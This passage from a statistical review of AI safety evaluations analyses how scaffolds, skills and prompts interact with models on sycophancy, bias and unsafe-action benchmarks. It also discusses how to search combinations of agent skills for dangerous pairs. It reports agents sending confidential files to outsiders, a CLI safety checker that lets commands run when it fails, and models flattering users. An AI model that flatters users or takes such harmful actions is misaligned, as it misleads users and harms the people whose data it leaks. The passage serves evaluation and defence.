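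Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses in the full design. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy responses that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, ReAct and the critic each lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and both effects passed an equivalence test at that margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

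These averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of sycophancy items on which each model resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
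| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

Map-reduce made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama much less so. The interaction between model and scaffold is 18.8 − (−16.8) = 35.6 points, while the scaffold's average effect on the two models is only 1 point. No order-preserving rescaling of the rates can remove this interaction, because the effect has opposite signs in the two models.

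Gringras compared 2,473 pairs of answers, each pair from the same model on the same item, with and without map-reduce. With map-reduce, 336 answers changed from sycophantic to non-sycophantic and 330 changed the other way, so the overall rate of sycophancy barely moved even though more than a quarter of the answers changed.

The critic's small average effect also hides larger effects on individual benchmarks. It lowered DeepSeek's score on BBQ by 9.6 points and raised its score on TruthfulQA by 9.7, so its overall effect on DeepSeek was only +0.6 points. GPT-5.2 lost 11.9 points on BBQ. The equivalence test shows that the critic's average effect is negligible for this mix of models and benchmarks, but a developer who uses one of these models can't conclude that adding a critic is harmless.

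Gringras tested the interactions with a Wald test, which checks whether a group of coefficients could plausibly all be zero. If there is no interaction, the test statistic should average about the number of coefficients. It was 493 for models and scaffolds (15 coefficients), 938 for benchmarks and scaffolds (9 coefficients), and 184 on the sycophancy items alone (12 coefficients). The scaffolds almost certainly affected these models differently.

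One reason for caution is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus, one of the models tested. Without Opus, the statistic for models and scaffolds is still 315 on 12 coefficients, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Opus, although the 35.6-point gap does.

### What 500 items per cell can detect

Gringras calculated that 500 items per group give 80% power to detect a fall of about 5.8 points from a baseline of 90%. That figure is for a scaffold's simple effect for one model on one benchmark. The minimum detectable interaction is √2 times as large, about 8.2 points. Detecting an interaction of 5.8 points would require 1,000 items per cell.

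The sycophancy rates are closer to 50%, where answers vary more. If the four cells for Opus and Llama were independent samples of 500, the interaction would have a standard error of 3.9 points and a minimum detectable effect of 11 points. The observed interaction of 35.6 points is nine standard errors from zero, with an approximate 95% interval from 28 to 43. Opus and Llama had the most extreme results of the five models, so choosing them after seeing the data probably exaggerates the interaction a little, but it can't account for most of it.

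The study's actual precision is somewhat better because every model answered the same items. If about 27% of a model's answers change under map-reduce, the change in its score has a standard error of at most 2.3 points. The difference between two models' changes then has a standard error of 3.3 points, which lowers the minimum detectable interaction to about 9 points. Some smaller differences could still matter. GPT-5.2 improved by 3.3 points under map-reduce and DeepSeek worsened by 4.2, a gap of 7.5 points, and the study would often miss a true difference of that size.

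Combining the four benchmarks gives around 2,500 items per cell for most models and lowers the smallest detectable difference to roughly 5 points. But averaging the benchmarks may hide larger differences between them. Map-reduce, for example, lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points while raising XSTest and OR-Bench scores by 8.4.

Gringras also varied the wording of a scaffold's instructions. Six models answered 300 BBQ items directly and through chains of four calls, whose instructions to check for bias ranged from minimal to aggressive. The aggressive version lowered Opus's accuracy by 2.3 points and Mistral's by 22.0. The interaction is 19.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 if the cells are treated as independent. The minimal version made the same number of calls but never changed a model's accuracy by more than 4 points, so the wording mattered more than the number of calls.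 Much of the loss in accuracy came on questions where the passage contained the answer. The models more often replied that they couldn't tell when they were told to look hard for bias.

### The role of the answer format

Part of the map-reduce effect comes from the multiple-choice format of BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test. When map-reduce divides an item into sub-questions, it usually drops the answer options. Gringras recorded the text passed between calls and found option markers in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions. The final call still receives the original item with its options.

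To see how much this matters, Gringras restored the options to every sub-question for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe or correct.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
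| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered most of the loss for Opus and none of it for Llama, although Llama's 95% interval (−6 to +6 points) means a modest benefit is possible. The missing options therefore explain a good part of the decline on these two benchmarks. However, the repaired version also told the models to consider the options, and that instruction alone may have helped.

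This experiment didn't include the sycophancy items, where Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions. Gringras suggests a different mechanism for those items, but treats it as exploratory. When Opus split an item, its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for Llama. Opus resisted the user in 46.0% of cases without such a mention and 18.7% with one. However, Opus wrote the sub-questions itself, so it may have mentioned the user's views on items where the user was harder to resist anyway.

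A separate experiment crossed the answer format with a scaffold. Five models answered 220 items, either as multiple-choice or as open questions, and either directly or by combining three answers to the full question. This scaffold never split the question, so it isn't the same as map-reduce. There were 1,100 answers in each cell:

| | Direct | Three answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 772 (70.2%) | 772 (70.2%) |
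| Open question | 843 (76.6%) | 837 (76.1%) |

The interaction is −0.5 points. If the answers were independent, its standard error would be about 2.7 points and the minimum detectable effect 7.5 points, so the result is evidence against a large interaction but not against one of a few points.

The effect of format varied much more between models. On the 70 sycophancy items in this experiment, open questions raised GPT-5.2's rate of resisting the user by 2.9 percentage points and Opus's by 32.9. Opus was the least sycophantic model on open questions, while GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in the other format. With two answers per item in each format, the interaction (the 30-point difference between the two models' format effects) has a standard error between 8 and 11 points, depending on how strongly the two answers to an item are correlated. The minimum detectable effect is therefore between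 23 and 32 points, so a 15-point interaction would probably have gone undetected.

Software scored the multiple-choice answers by matching them to a key, while another AI model judged the open ones. A scoring method can create an interaction if it makes more mistakes in one cell than in the others. Gringras found that a keyword-based scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, because it tended to misread the longer output of scaffolded models. Unreadable answers can also create an interaction. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks together, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, and by 10.7 if they are left out.

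These problems affect how to interpret the interaction more than whether it exists. A developer who runs Opus through this scaffold on these items will see the lower score. But the experiment doesn't show that the scaffold changed Opus's underlying tendency to flatter users, and Gringras doesn't claim that it did. The study covers bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, not dangerous capabilities, for which the interactions may differ in size.

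### Do the parts of an agent simply add up?

*More Is Not Always Better* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its 32-cell experiment, described earlier, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with every combination of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With each combination, the model answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires finding and combining facts. The score, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the correct answer.

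The paper calls the effects of the components "primarily additive" because a statistical model with five separate effects predicted held-out cells better than one that also included their ten pairwise interactions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the tool component alone accounts for 86% of the variation among the 32 cells. Agents with tools scored 0.204 on average, and agents without them scored 0.043. A large difference was almost inevitable, since agents without the tool component also lacked the command for submitting a final answer. A model using only whether the agent had tools would predict about 84% of the variation in held-out cells, compared with 87% for the model with all five effects.

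The other components have small main effects. Planning lowers the score by 0.033 and memory by 0.019, while reasoning raises it by 0.012 and reflection by 0.006. It matters whether the experiment could have detected interactions of similar size.

The published cell averages are enough to answer it. After fitting all separate effects and pairwise interactions, the cells still scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of about 0.031. A pairwise interaction combines four averages of eight cells each, so its standard error is

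2 × 0.031 / √8 = 0.022

and its minimum detectable effect is about 0.06. That is almost twice planning's main effect. The largest estimated pairwise interaction, between reasoning and reflection, is 0.031, or 1.4 standard errors from zero. An interaction as large as the main effect of any component except tools would probably have been missed.

The paper also compares the two models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower values are better. With 32 cells, each extra term adds ln 32 = 3.47 to the BIC, so the ten pairwise terms add about 34.7. Those terms raised the explained share of variation from 91.6% to 93.7%, but this better fit lowers the BIC by only about 9. The simpler model's BIC is therefore lower by roughly 25, a difference the paper describes as decisive.

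The ten interaction terms would have had to explain two-thirds of the variation left over by the separate effects to overcome the penalty. If only one pair interacted, its interaction would need to be about 0.10, three times planning's main effect. The penalty is reasonable for making predictions from 32 noisy averages, because estimating ten small interactions badly makes predictions worse than ignoring them does. But this means a simpler model can predict better even when the interactions are real.

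The test on held-out cells isn't independent confirmation either. In a balanced design like this one, predicting each cell from the others inflates the unexplained share of variation by a fixed factor, which is about 1.5 with six parameters and 4 with sixteen:

- separate effects only: 8.4% × 1.5 ≈ 13% unexplained
- with pairwise interactions: 6.3% × 4 ≈ 25% unexplained

The 87% and 75% therefore follow directly from how well the two models fit the data, the same information that determines the BIC.

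In this experiment, adding up the separate effects predicts the scores reasonably well, mainly because tools matter so much more than everything else. The pairwise terms together explain no more than ten meaningless terms typically would, so the data show no sign of pairwise interactions, but they can't rule out interactions as large as the effects of planning or memory.

### A three-way synergy that shrank

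The same paper reports a much larger interaction among tools, reasoning and reflection. Here are the scores with planning and memory off:

| | Neither | Reasoning | Reflection | Both | Interaction of reasoning and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.054 | −0.048 |
| With tools | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.271 | +0.126 |

With tools on, adding either reasoning or reflection alone lowers the score by about 0.07, but adding both lowers it by only 0.013. The interaction between reasoning and reflection is therefore 0.126 with tools on, compared with −0.048 with tools off. The difference between these, about 0.175 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.352), is the three-way interaction, and it is larger than the average effect of tools.

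The interval implies a standard error of about 0.089 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.25, close to the score of the best agent in the experiment. If the true synergy were 0.175, a study of this size would detect it only half the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 200 questions per cell instead of 100. The paper's *p*-value of 0.027 comes from a one-sided test, and the two-sided value would be about 0.054.

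The authors also highlighted this interaction because it was the largest in their data, so it is likely to be an overestimate. Several other results in the paper also suggest this. The estimate of 0.175 applies only when planning and memory are both off. Calculated from the published averages, the same three-way interaction is 0.163 with only planning on, −0.003 with only memory on and 0.057 with both on. The average over the four settings is 0.098.

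Some of the cells with tools were run ten times in total, each time with a different random seed. The interaction between reasoning and reflection was 0.126 in the original run, but it averages 0.045 over all ten runs and about 0.036 without the original. The published ten-run results leave out the cells without tools, so the full three-way interaction can't be re-estimated, but the with-tools interaction that made it large has mostly disappeared.

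The synergy doesn't appear clearly elsewhere either. It was about 0.01 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The averages for Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, give −0.054 on the original HotpotQA questions. These estimates are probably as noisy as the first one, so they don't prove that the synergy is absent. The paper presents the synergy as an exploratory observation that needs more runs.

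Adding only the average three-way interaction to the five separate effects nevertheless improves BIC by about 5, whereas adding the ten pairwise terms worsens it by 25. The three-way term alone explains about 2% of the variation among the 32 cells, nearly as much as all ten pairwise terms together. This isn't strong evidence for the synergy, because picking the best-looking of many terms will often produce such an improvement by chance. But it does show that we can learn little about any one interaction by rejecting a large group together.

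### Twenty office tasks

Li and colleagues measured success in ClawsBench on 20 office tasks, each attempted five times in every condition. The five pairings of model and agent framework with all four cells gave these success rates:

| Model and framework | Neither | Skills | Meta prompt | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0% | 22% | 26% | 39% | −9 pp |
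| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 2% | 26% | 27% | 41% | −10 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 8% | 55% | 62% | 58% | −51 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% | 58% | 58% | 56% | −60 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10% | 56% | 59% | 61% | −44 pp |

Li and colleagues describe the effects for Flash-Lite as approximately additive because neither interaction is significant, but 20 tasks provide little power to detect one. In a pilot, differences between tasks accounted for 48% of the variance in scores, and differences between attempts at the same task accounted for the rest. If the same split holds for Flash-Lite on OpenClaw, the variation between attempts gives the interaction a standard error of 5.6 points. The minimum detectable effect would then be 16 points, even if the interaction were identical on every task.

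The interaction probably does vary between tasks. If its standard deviation is 40 points, as in the earlier worked example, then

standard error = √((0.16 + 0.063) / 20) ≈ 10.5 points

where 0.16 is the variance between tasks and 0.063 is the contribution from repeated attempts. The minimum detectable effect is then about 30 points, and the approximate 95% interval for the interaction runs from −30 to +12. Li and colleagues also corrected for testing twelve effects in each pairing. At the strictest cut-off under this correction, the minimum rises to about 39 points.

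That interval includes both zero and −22 points. An interaction of zero would mean that the two aids were additive, and Flash-Lite would complete 48% of tasks with both. An interaction of −22 points would mean that the skills added nothing once the agent had the meta prompt, and it would complete 26%. The observed 39% is an interaction of −9 points, and distinguishing that from zero would take about 215 tasks with five attempts each. Adding attempts to the same 20 tasks could never bring the minimum detectable effect below 25 points.

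The stronger models have interactions large enough for this small experiment to detect. Li and colleagues attribute them to a limit on how many of the tasks an agent can complete. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the two aids' separate effects predicts a success rate of 109% with both, so even a perfect score would give an interaction of −9 percentage points. The highest success rate in any of the 33 conditions was 64%. If that is close to the practical limit, Pro's interaction could not have been much above −45 points.

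But the two aids may also give much of the same help. Without either one, agents often invented commands that didn't exist or gave up within a few steps. If skills and the meta prompt each solve these problems, whichever is added second has less left to fix. To separate this explanation from the limit on success rates, an evaluator would need tasks that the agent fails with either aid alone but could plausibly complete with both. Harder tasks would not necessarily meet this condition.

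### Unsafe actions in the same experiment

ClawsBench also has 24 tasks that offer the agent a chance to do harm, such as sending confidential files to an outsider. These are the rates of unsafe actions:

| Model and framework | Neither | Skills | Meta prompt | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0% | 18% | 17% | 23% | −12 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 0% | 48% | 13% | 33% | −28 pp |
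| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 4% | 18% | 14% | 10% | −18 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% | 9% | 15% | 13% | −11 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 1% | 21% | 15% | 13% | −22 pp |

The meta prompt includes safety rules. Li and colleagues conclude that skills raise the rate of unsafe actions and that the meta prompt counteracts the increase. They report significant interactions for Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI and for Sonnet on Claude Code. When skills are on, the meta prompt reduces unsafe actions by 15 points in the first case and 8 points in the second.

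However, the interaction makes the meta prompt look more protective than it is. For Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI, nearly half of the 28-point interaction arises because the meta prompt raises the rate from 0% to 13% when skills are off. An agent with no instructions can do very little, whether harmful or not, and the meta prompt also contains advice on getting work done. The meta prompt's main effect in this setting is about −1 point. On OpenClaw, it slightly raises the estimated rate for Flash-Lite and Sonnet even when skills are on.

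All five interactions are negative, and their average is about −18 points. With 24 tasks and the same assumption about variation between tasks as before, the minimum detectable effect for Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI is about 27 points. An experiment of this size would detect an 18-point interaction less than half the time, so the mix of significant and non-significant results doesn't show that the frameworks differ.

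There is better evidence that skills are more dangerous on Gemini CLI than on OpenClaw. Flash-Lite took no unsafe actions on either framework when it had neither aid. With skills alone, its rate of unsafe actions was 18% on OpenClaw and 48% on Gemini CLI. The interaction between framework and skills is therefore 30 points, and the published intervals imply a standard error of roughly 8.5 points. Li and colleagues trace the difference to a safety checker in Gemini CLI that lets commands run when it is switched off or fails to start.

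An evaluator who compared the two frameworks without skills would have found 0% unsafe actions on both. But the agents also completed almost none of the ordinary tasks in that condition, so the zeros were little evidence of safety. Much as in the original worry about tool A and skill B, the weaker safeguards made no visible difference until the agent had instructions that let it act.

### Estimates beside what each design could detect

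The table compares some of these interactions with the approximate smallest effect each design could detect at 80% power. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how much items or tasks vary.

| Interaction | Items or tasks per cell | Estimate | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce and model, sycophancy | 500 | 35.6 pp | 9–11 pp |
| Bias instructions and model, BBQ | 300 | 19.7 pp | 10 pp |
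| Answer format and model, sycophancy | 70 | 30 pp | 23–32 pp |
| Tools, reasoning and reflection | 100 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Skills and meta prompt, Flash-Lite's success on OpenClaw | 20 | −9 pp | 16–30 pp |
| Skills and meta prompt, Pro's success | 20 | −51 pp | 18–31 pp |
| Skills and meta prompt, Flash-Lite's unsafe actions on Gemini CLI | 24 | −28 pp | 14–27 pp |

Several of these interactions are larger than the corresponding main effects, so an evaluator shouldn't assume, as Gelman did to get his factor of 16, that an interaction is about half the size of a main effect. But the estimates in the table are not a representative sample of interactions in AI systems. Most stand out because they were the largest in their experiment, and designs with a few dozen tasks were unlikely to detect smaller ones.

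A harm that appears only in combination can be even larger. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports rates of harmful outcomes near 0% for the parts alone and over 90% for the combination in one model. If the true rates are 0% and 90%, five independent runs of each condition give Fisher's exact test about 92% power to detect the difference. If the combination causes harm in only 20% of runs, power with the same number of runs is below 1%.

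## Searching among many possible combinations

The experiments in the previous section crossed factors that someone had already chosen. An evaluator who doesn't know which capabilities are dangerous together has to search through combinations of them, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of capabilities.

| On/off parts | Pairs | Triples | Complete configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
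| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 651 | 211,575 | about 45.8 million | about 10¹⁹⁶ |

The second row comes from *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers downloaded 1,520 skills, which are add-ons for agents, from the public registry ClawHub and looked for pairs that might be dangerous when a user installs both.

### Flagging pairs by rule

Wang and colleagues scanned each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities and listed ten forbidden combinations of them. One is reading files and sending data over the network, which together would let an agent leak private documents. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination on their own. The paper calls the other 651 "individually safe", meaning only that none of them did. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of the pairs (22.25%) matched a forbidden combination when the two skills'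 capabilities were combined.

These flags mark possible harms, not observed ones. The scanner looks for patterns of words and code, so a note that a skill needs no API keys can count as evidence that it handles them. To check the flags, Wang and colleagues drew 200 matches, each with one pair and one forbidden combination. Two language models labelled every match and a person made the final decision. After weighting, 18.2% of matches were valid (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%), meaning that both capabilities exist and the harm is plausible. This suggests that about 4% of all pairs, or roughly 8,600, carry a real risk. The audit had only one human judge, who saw the models' labels first. It also covered only flagged pairs, so it can't show how many of the 164,500 pairs that the scanner passed are dangerous.

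In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues sent six models the same harmful request and changed only the skills listed in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 cases with no skills listed, 12 with an unrelated pair and 11 with a flagged pair, so the flagged pair didn't make them more willing to comply. But the models answered in text and had no tools to run, so the experiment couldn't test whether the flagged pair makes a harm possible. With 18 answers per condition, it also couldn't reliably detect a difference between the two pairs smaller than about 45 percentage points.

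The study leaves combinations of three capabilities to future work, but its own rules make searching them unnecessary because every forbidden combination of three contains a forbidden pair. The list of forbidden combinations therefore omits any harm that needs three capabilities, any two of which are harmless together.

### More tests and more cells

Searching among many combinations takes more resources because the evaluator needs a stricter cut-off for each test and has to run more configurations.

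The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each one uses a level of 0.5%, and the cut-off rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.81. The required sample is proportional to the square of the cut-off plus 0.84, so it grows by

(2.81 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.7

This multiplier rises slowly because the tails of a normal curve are thin, and a small increase in the cut-off removes most of the remaining false positives. The last column below assumes that every combination has its own cell and that the evaluator compares each cell with a shared control. As before, the harm to detect is 20 points and σ is 50 points, so a single comparison takes 98 trials per cell.

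| Combinations tested | Trials per cell, relative to a single test | Total trials, without the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1,700 |
| 45 (all pairs of ten parts) | 2.1 | 9,500 |
| 1,023 (all configurations of ten parts except the control) | 3.1 | 307,000 |
| 211,575 (all pairs of 651 skills) | 4.6 | 95 million |

Increasing the number of pairs from 45 to 211,575 roughly doubles the trials needed per cell, but it multiplies the number of cells by 4,700. Testing only the pairs that Wang and colleagues flagged would still take about 19 million trials.

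A factorial design reduces the total by using each trial to test many pairs. If an evaluator switches each of the ten parts on or off independently, any given pair is on together in a quarter of the trials. Detecting a harm that needs one particular pair took 784 trials in a two-factor experiment. With the correction for 45 tests, about 1,680 trials give 80% power for whichever pair is dangerous, compared with 9,500 when each pair has its own cell. This works only if the other eight parts neither cause nor block the harm.

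Dziak, Collins and Wagner (2013), in *FactorialPowerPlan SAS Macro Users' Guide*, a manual for planning factorial experiments in the behavioural sciences, advise against applying the correction to planned tests of main effects and interactions. That is reasonable for a few effects that someone had reason to test, but an uncorrected search through 211,575 harmless pairs would produce about 10,600 false positives. For a search among 45 pairs, an evaluator could use the ordinary 5% cut-off and test any flagged pairs in a new experiment. A false alarm would then require some extra trials, while a missed danger may reach users.

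### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the cells, chosen so that the evaluator can still estimate the effects of interest. It does this by making some effects indistinguishable from others.

Take three parts, A, B and C. A complete design has eight cells, and one possible half of it has four: A only, B only, C only, and all three. From these cells, the evaluator would estimate

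main effect of C = (all three + C only) / 2 − (A only + B only) / 2

interaction of A and B = all three − A only − B only + C only

The second line is exactly twice the first, whatever the four rates are. The two effects are aliases, meaning the data contain one number for both, so more trials can't separate them. An analyst who reports that number as C's main effect is assuming that A and B don't interact.

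Suppose the agent causes harm in 40% of trials when it has both A and B, and never otherwise, so C has no effect. The four rates are then 0%, 0%, 0% and 40%, and C appears to raise the rate by 20 points, the same as A and B. In the other half of the design (none of the three, A and B, A and C, B and C), C would appear to lower the rate by 20 points. If C were instead a safeguard that blocked the harm, the first half would show no harm, because it never tests A and B without C.

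Larger designs have less damaging aliases. For ten parts, an evaluator can choose 128 of the 1,024 configurations so that no pairwise interaction is an alias of a main effect or of another pairwise interaction. Each pairwise interaction still has aliases among interactions of three or more parts. Suppose a harm occurs in 20% of trials when three particular parts are on. Each pair of those parts will show a 10-point interaction. For some sets of three, an unrelated pair will also show a 10-point interaction, so the evaluator could investigate the wrong parts.

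Dziak and colleagues explain that a fractional design has the same power as the complete design for the effects it includes, as long as the interactions it ignores are negligible. If they aren't, power may be lower or misleadingly high, and false positives may be more common. A fractional design therefore needs fewer configurations but the same number of trials. The search among 45 pairs still takes about 1,680 trials, or 13 in each of the 128 configurations. Having fewer configurations hardly helps if changing one means editing a list of tools, but it helps much more with skills added by fine-tuning, where every configuration is another model to train.

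Dziak and colleagues also consider it infeasible to compare all the cells with one another once there are more than two or three factors, and recommend concentrating on main effects and simpler interactions. The 3,136 trials calculated earlier for comparing every cell with the control may be feasible for five on/off parts, but the table above supports their view for ten.

### Covering arrays

Software testers face a similar problem, because a program may fail only under a particular combination of settings. They often use a covering array, a list of configurations that includes every combination of levels for any two factors at least once. NIST (2019), the US standards agency, contrasts these with orthogonal arrays, in which every such combination appears equally often. The fractional designs above have that balance, which lets an evaluator estimate effects from them. Covering arrays lack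 it but need fewer configurations.

Six configurations are enough for ten on/off parts:

| Configuration | Parts switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

This follows a construction that *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) documents for the mathematics software SageMath. Each part is on in three of the last five configurations, and no two parts have the same three. Two sets of three chosen from five must overlap, so any two parts are on together in at least one configuration. Because the sets differ, each part is also on in at least one configuration where the other is off. Both are off in configuration 1.

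In general, *N* configurations can cover every pair among at most *k* parts, where *k* is the number of ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ things from *N* − 1, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five configurations cover up to four parts, which matches an example NIST gives in full, and six cover up to ten. Thirteen cover up to 792 parts, enough to include all 211,575 pairs of skills from ClawHub. But twelve of them would each have about 380 skills installed, and an agent with 380 skills may behave very differently from one with two.

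A single configuration with every part on would test every pair together. The other configurations are useful when one part blocks the harm from another, because for every pair, the array includes each part on while the other is off. But a third part can still block the harm from a dangerous pair. Parts 1 and 10 are on together only in configuration 4, where parts 4, 5, 7 and 8 are also on. If any of those four makes the agent ask for permission, the harm from 1 and 10 may never appear. Covering every combination of three parts would solve this, and LogiGear Magazine describes an array that does so for ten on/off parts in 13 configurations.

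A software test usually gives the same result each time, so one run per configuration is enough, but an agent may cause harm in only some runs. If it does so with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *r* runs is (1 − *p*)^*r*. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the evaluator needs 14 runs of the relevant configuration when *p* is 20%, 59 when it is 5%, and 299 when it is 1%. Testing all six configurations this many times takes 84, 354 or 1,794 runs. These numbers assume that the harm never occurs without the pair. If it sometimes does, one case isn't enough to show that the pair is dangerous, and the evaluator has to compare the rates of harm with and without the pair.

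Each configuration with six parts on contains 15 pairs, so a harm appearing in one doesn't by itself show which pair caused it. The evaluator can narrow the candidates by comparing results across configurations. If harm occurs only in configuration 4, and a single pair is responsible, it must be 1 and 10, 4 and 8, or 5 and 7, because every other pair in that configuration also appears in another one. Whichever pair is dangerous, the six results reduce the 45 possible pairs to three, which the evaluator can test separately. This method fails if several pairs are dangerous, if a single part or a set of three is responsible, or if some configurations had too few runs for the harm to show up.

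### Pooling weak evidence

Designs reduce the number of configurations, while a hierarchical model is meant to get more information from the data. It treats the interactions of all 45 pairs as draws from one distribution, estimates how widely they vary, and uses that variation to adjust the estimate for each pair.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. It fits Bayesian models to evaluation results grouped by AI model, subject area and task. Estimates within a group move towards the group's average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Luettgau and colleagues claim that this gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation, and that multiple tests need no separate correction because one Bayesian model estimates everything at once.

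Shrinkage corrects the exaggeration described earlier, where the significant results of small experiments are far too large on average. It also shrinks a rare but real danger. In the simplest case, where interactions vary around zero, the model keeps this share of each estimate:

τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true interactions across pairs, and *s* is the standard error of each estimate. Suppose one of the 45 pairs has an interaction of 40 points and the other 44 have none. Then τ is about √(40²/45), or 6 points. With 400 trials, *s* is 10 points, so the model shrinks each estimate to 36/136, or about a quarter, of its raw value. If the raw estimate for the interacting pair is exactly 40 points, the model's estimate is about 11, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 21. The ordinary test would have flagged this pair even after correcting for 45 tests, because the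 raw estimate is four standard errors from zero. With 1,680 trials, the model's estimate would be about 24 points.

The problem is the assumption that the interactions of all pairs follow one bell curve. If most pairs do nothing and a few interact strongly, the evaluator should use a distribution with heavier tails, which shrinks small estimates strongly and leaves large ones almost unchanged. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses shrinkage to draw conclusions about cells whose individual results were inconclusive. That makes sense for studying whether stopping an evaluation early changes its results, but in a search for one unusual pair it could lead to the wrong conclusion about the dangerous cell.

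Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two results as equivalent if the narrower 95% interval lies entirely inside the wider one. That rule would be risky here. Suppose a control causes harm in 50 of 500 runs and the combination does so in 2 of 10. The control's interval runs from about 8% to 13%, and the combination's from about 5% to 50%. They would count as equivalent under the rule, although the combination could easily be three times as dangerous. The fewer runs the combination gets, the wider its interval becomes and the more easily it passes as equivalent to the control.

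One of their examples estimates an interaction directly. Four language models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort. The statistical model estimated a separate effect of reasoning for each language model and each difficulty level. More effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks. For o1 on hard tasks, the interval included zero, and the paper concludes that reasoning was not effective there. But this conclusion again relies on comparing significance levels, a problem that using a Bayesian model doesn't fix by itself. The evaluator needs an interval for the difference between the effects on hard and easier tasks, which the fitted model can provide.

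### Choosing pairs by judgement

Evaluators can also limit testing to combinations that offer a plausible route to harm. For a break-in, they might list the steps, note which tools and skills help with each, and test only pairs that let the agent complete steps it otherwise couldn't. Reducing 45 pairs to five would lower the total from 9,500 trials to about 730. With fewer tests, each pair also needs fewer trials.

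*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a systematic way to do this, based on methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and trace paths from each to possible harms. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a chosen set of scenarios and combines estimates from people and language models in a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of separate events.

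In a power station, engineers can calculate the risk of a combined failure from the known failure rates of the parts and how they connect. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern AI systems don't divide into parts like this and can fail in ways nobody anticipated. An expert who rates the danger of combining tool A with skill B is therefore guessing the interaction rather than calculating it. The guess may still be good, especially when the mechanism is obvious. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise current practice for choosing what to test based on undocumented assumptions. Their own method is also selective, but it leaves a record that others can dispute.

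Judgement fails when a dangerous combination has no obvious mechanism. An evaluator can check for this by testing a random sample of the rejected pairs. If three of 40 rejected pairs are dangerous, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues could have estimated how many dangers their scanner missed by auditing a random sample of unflagged pairs.

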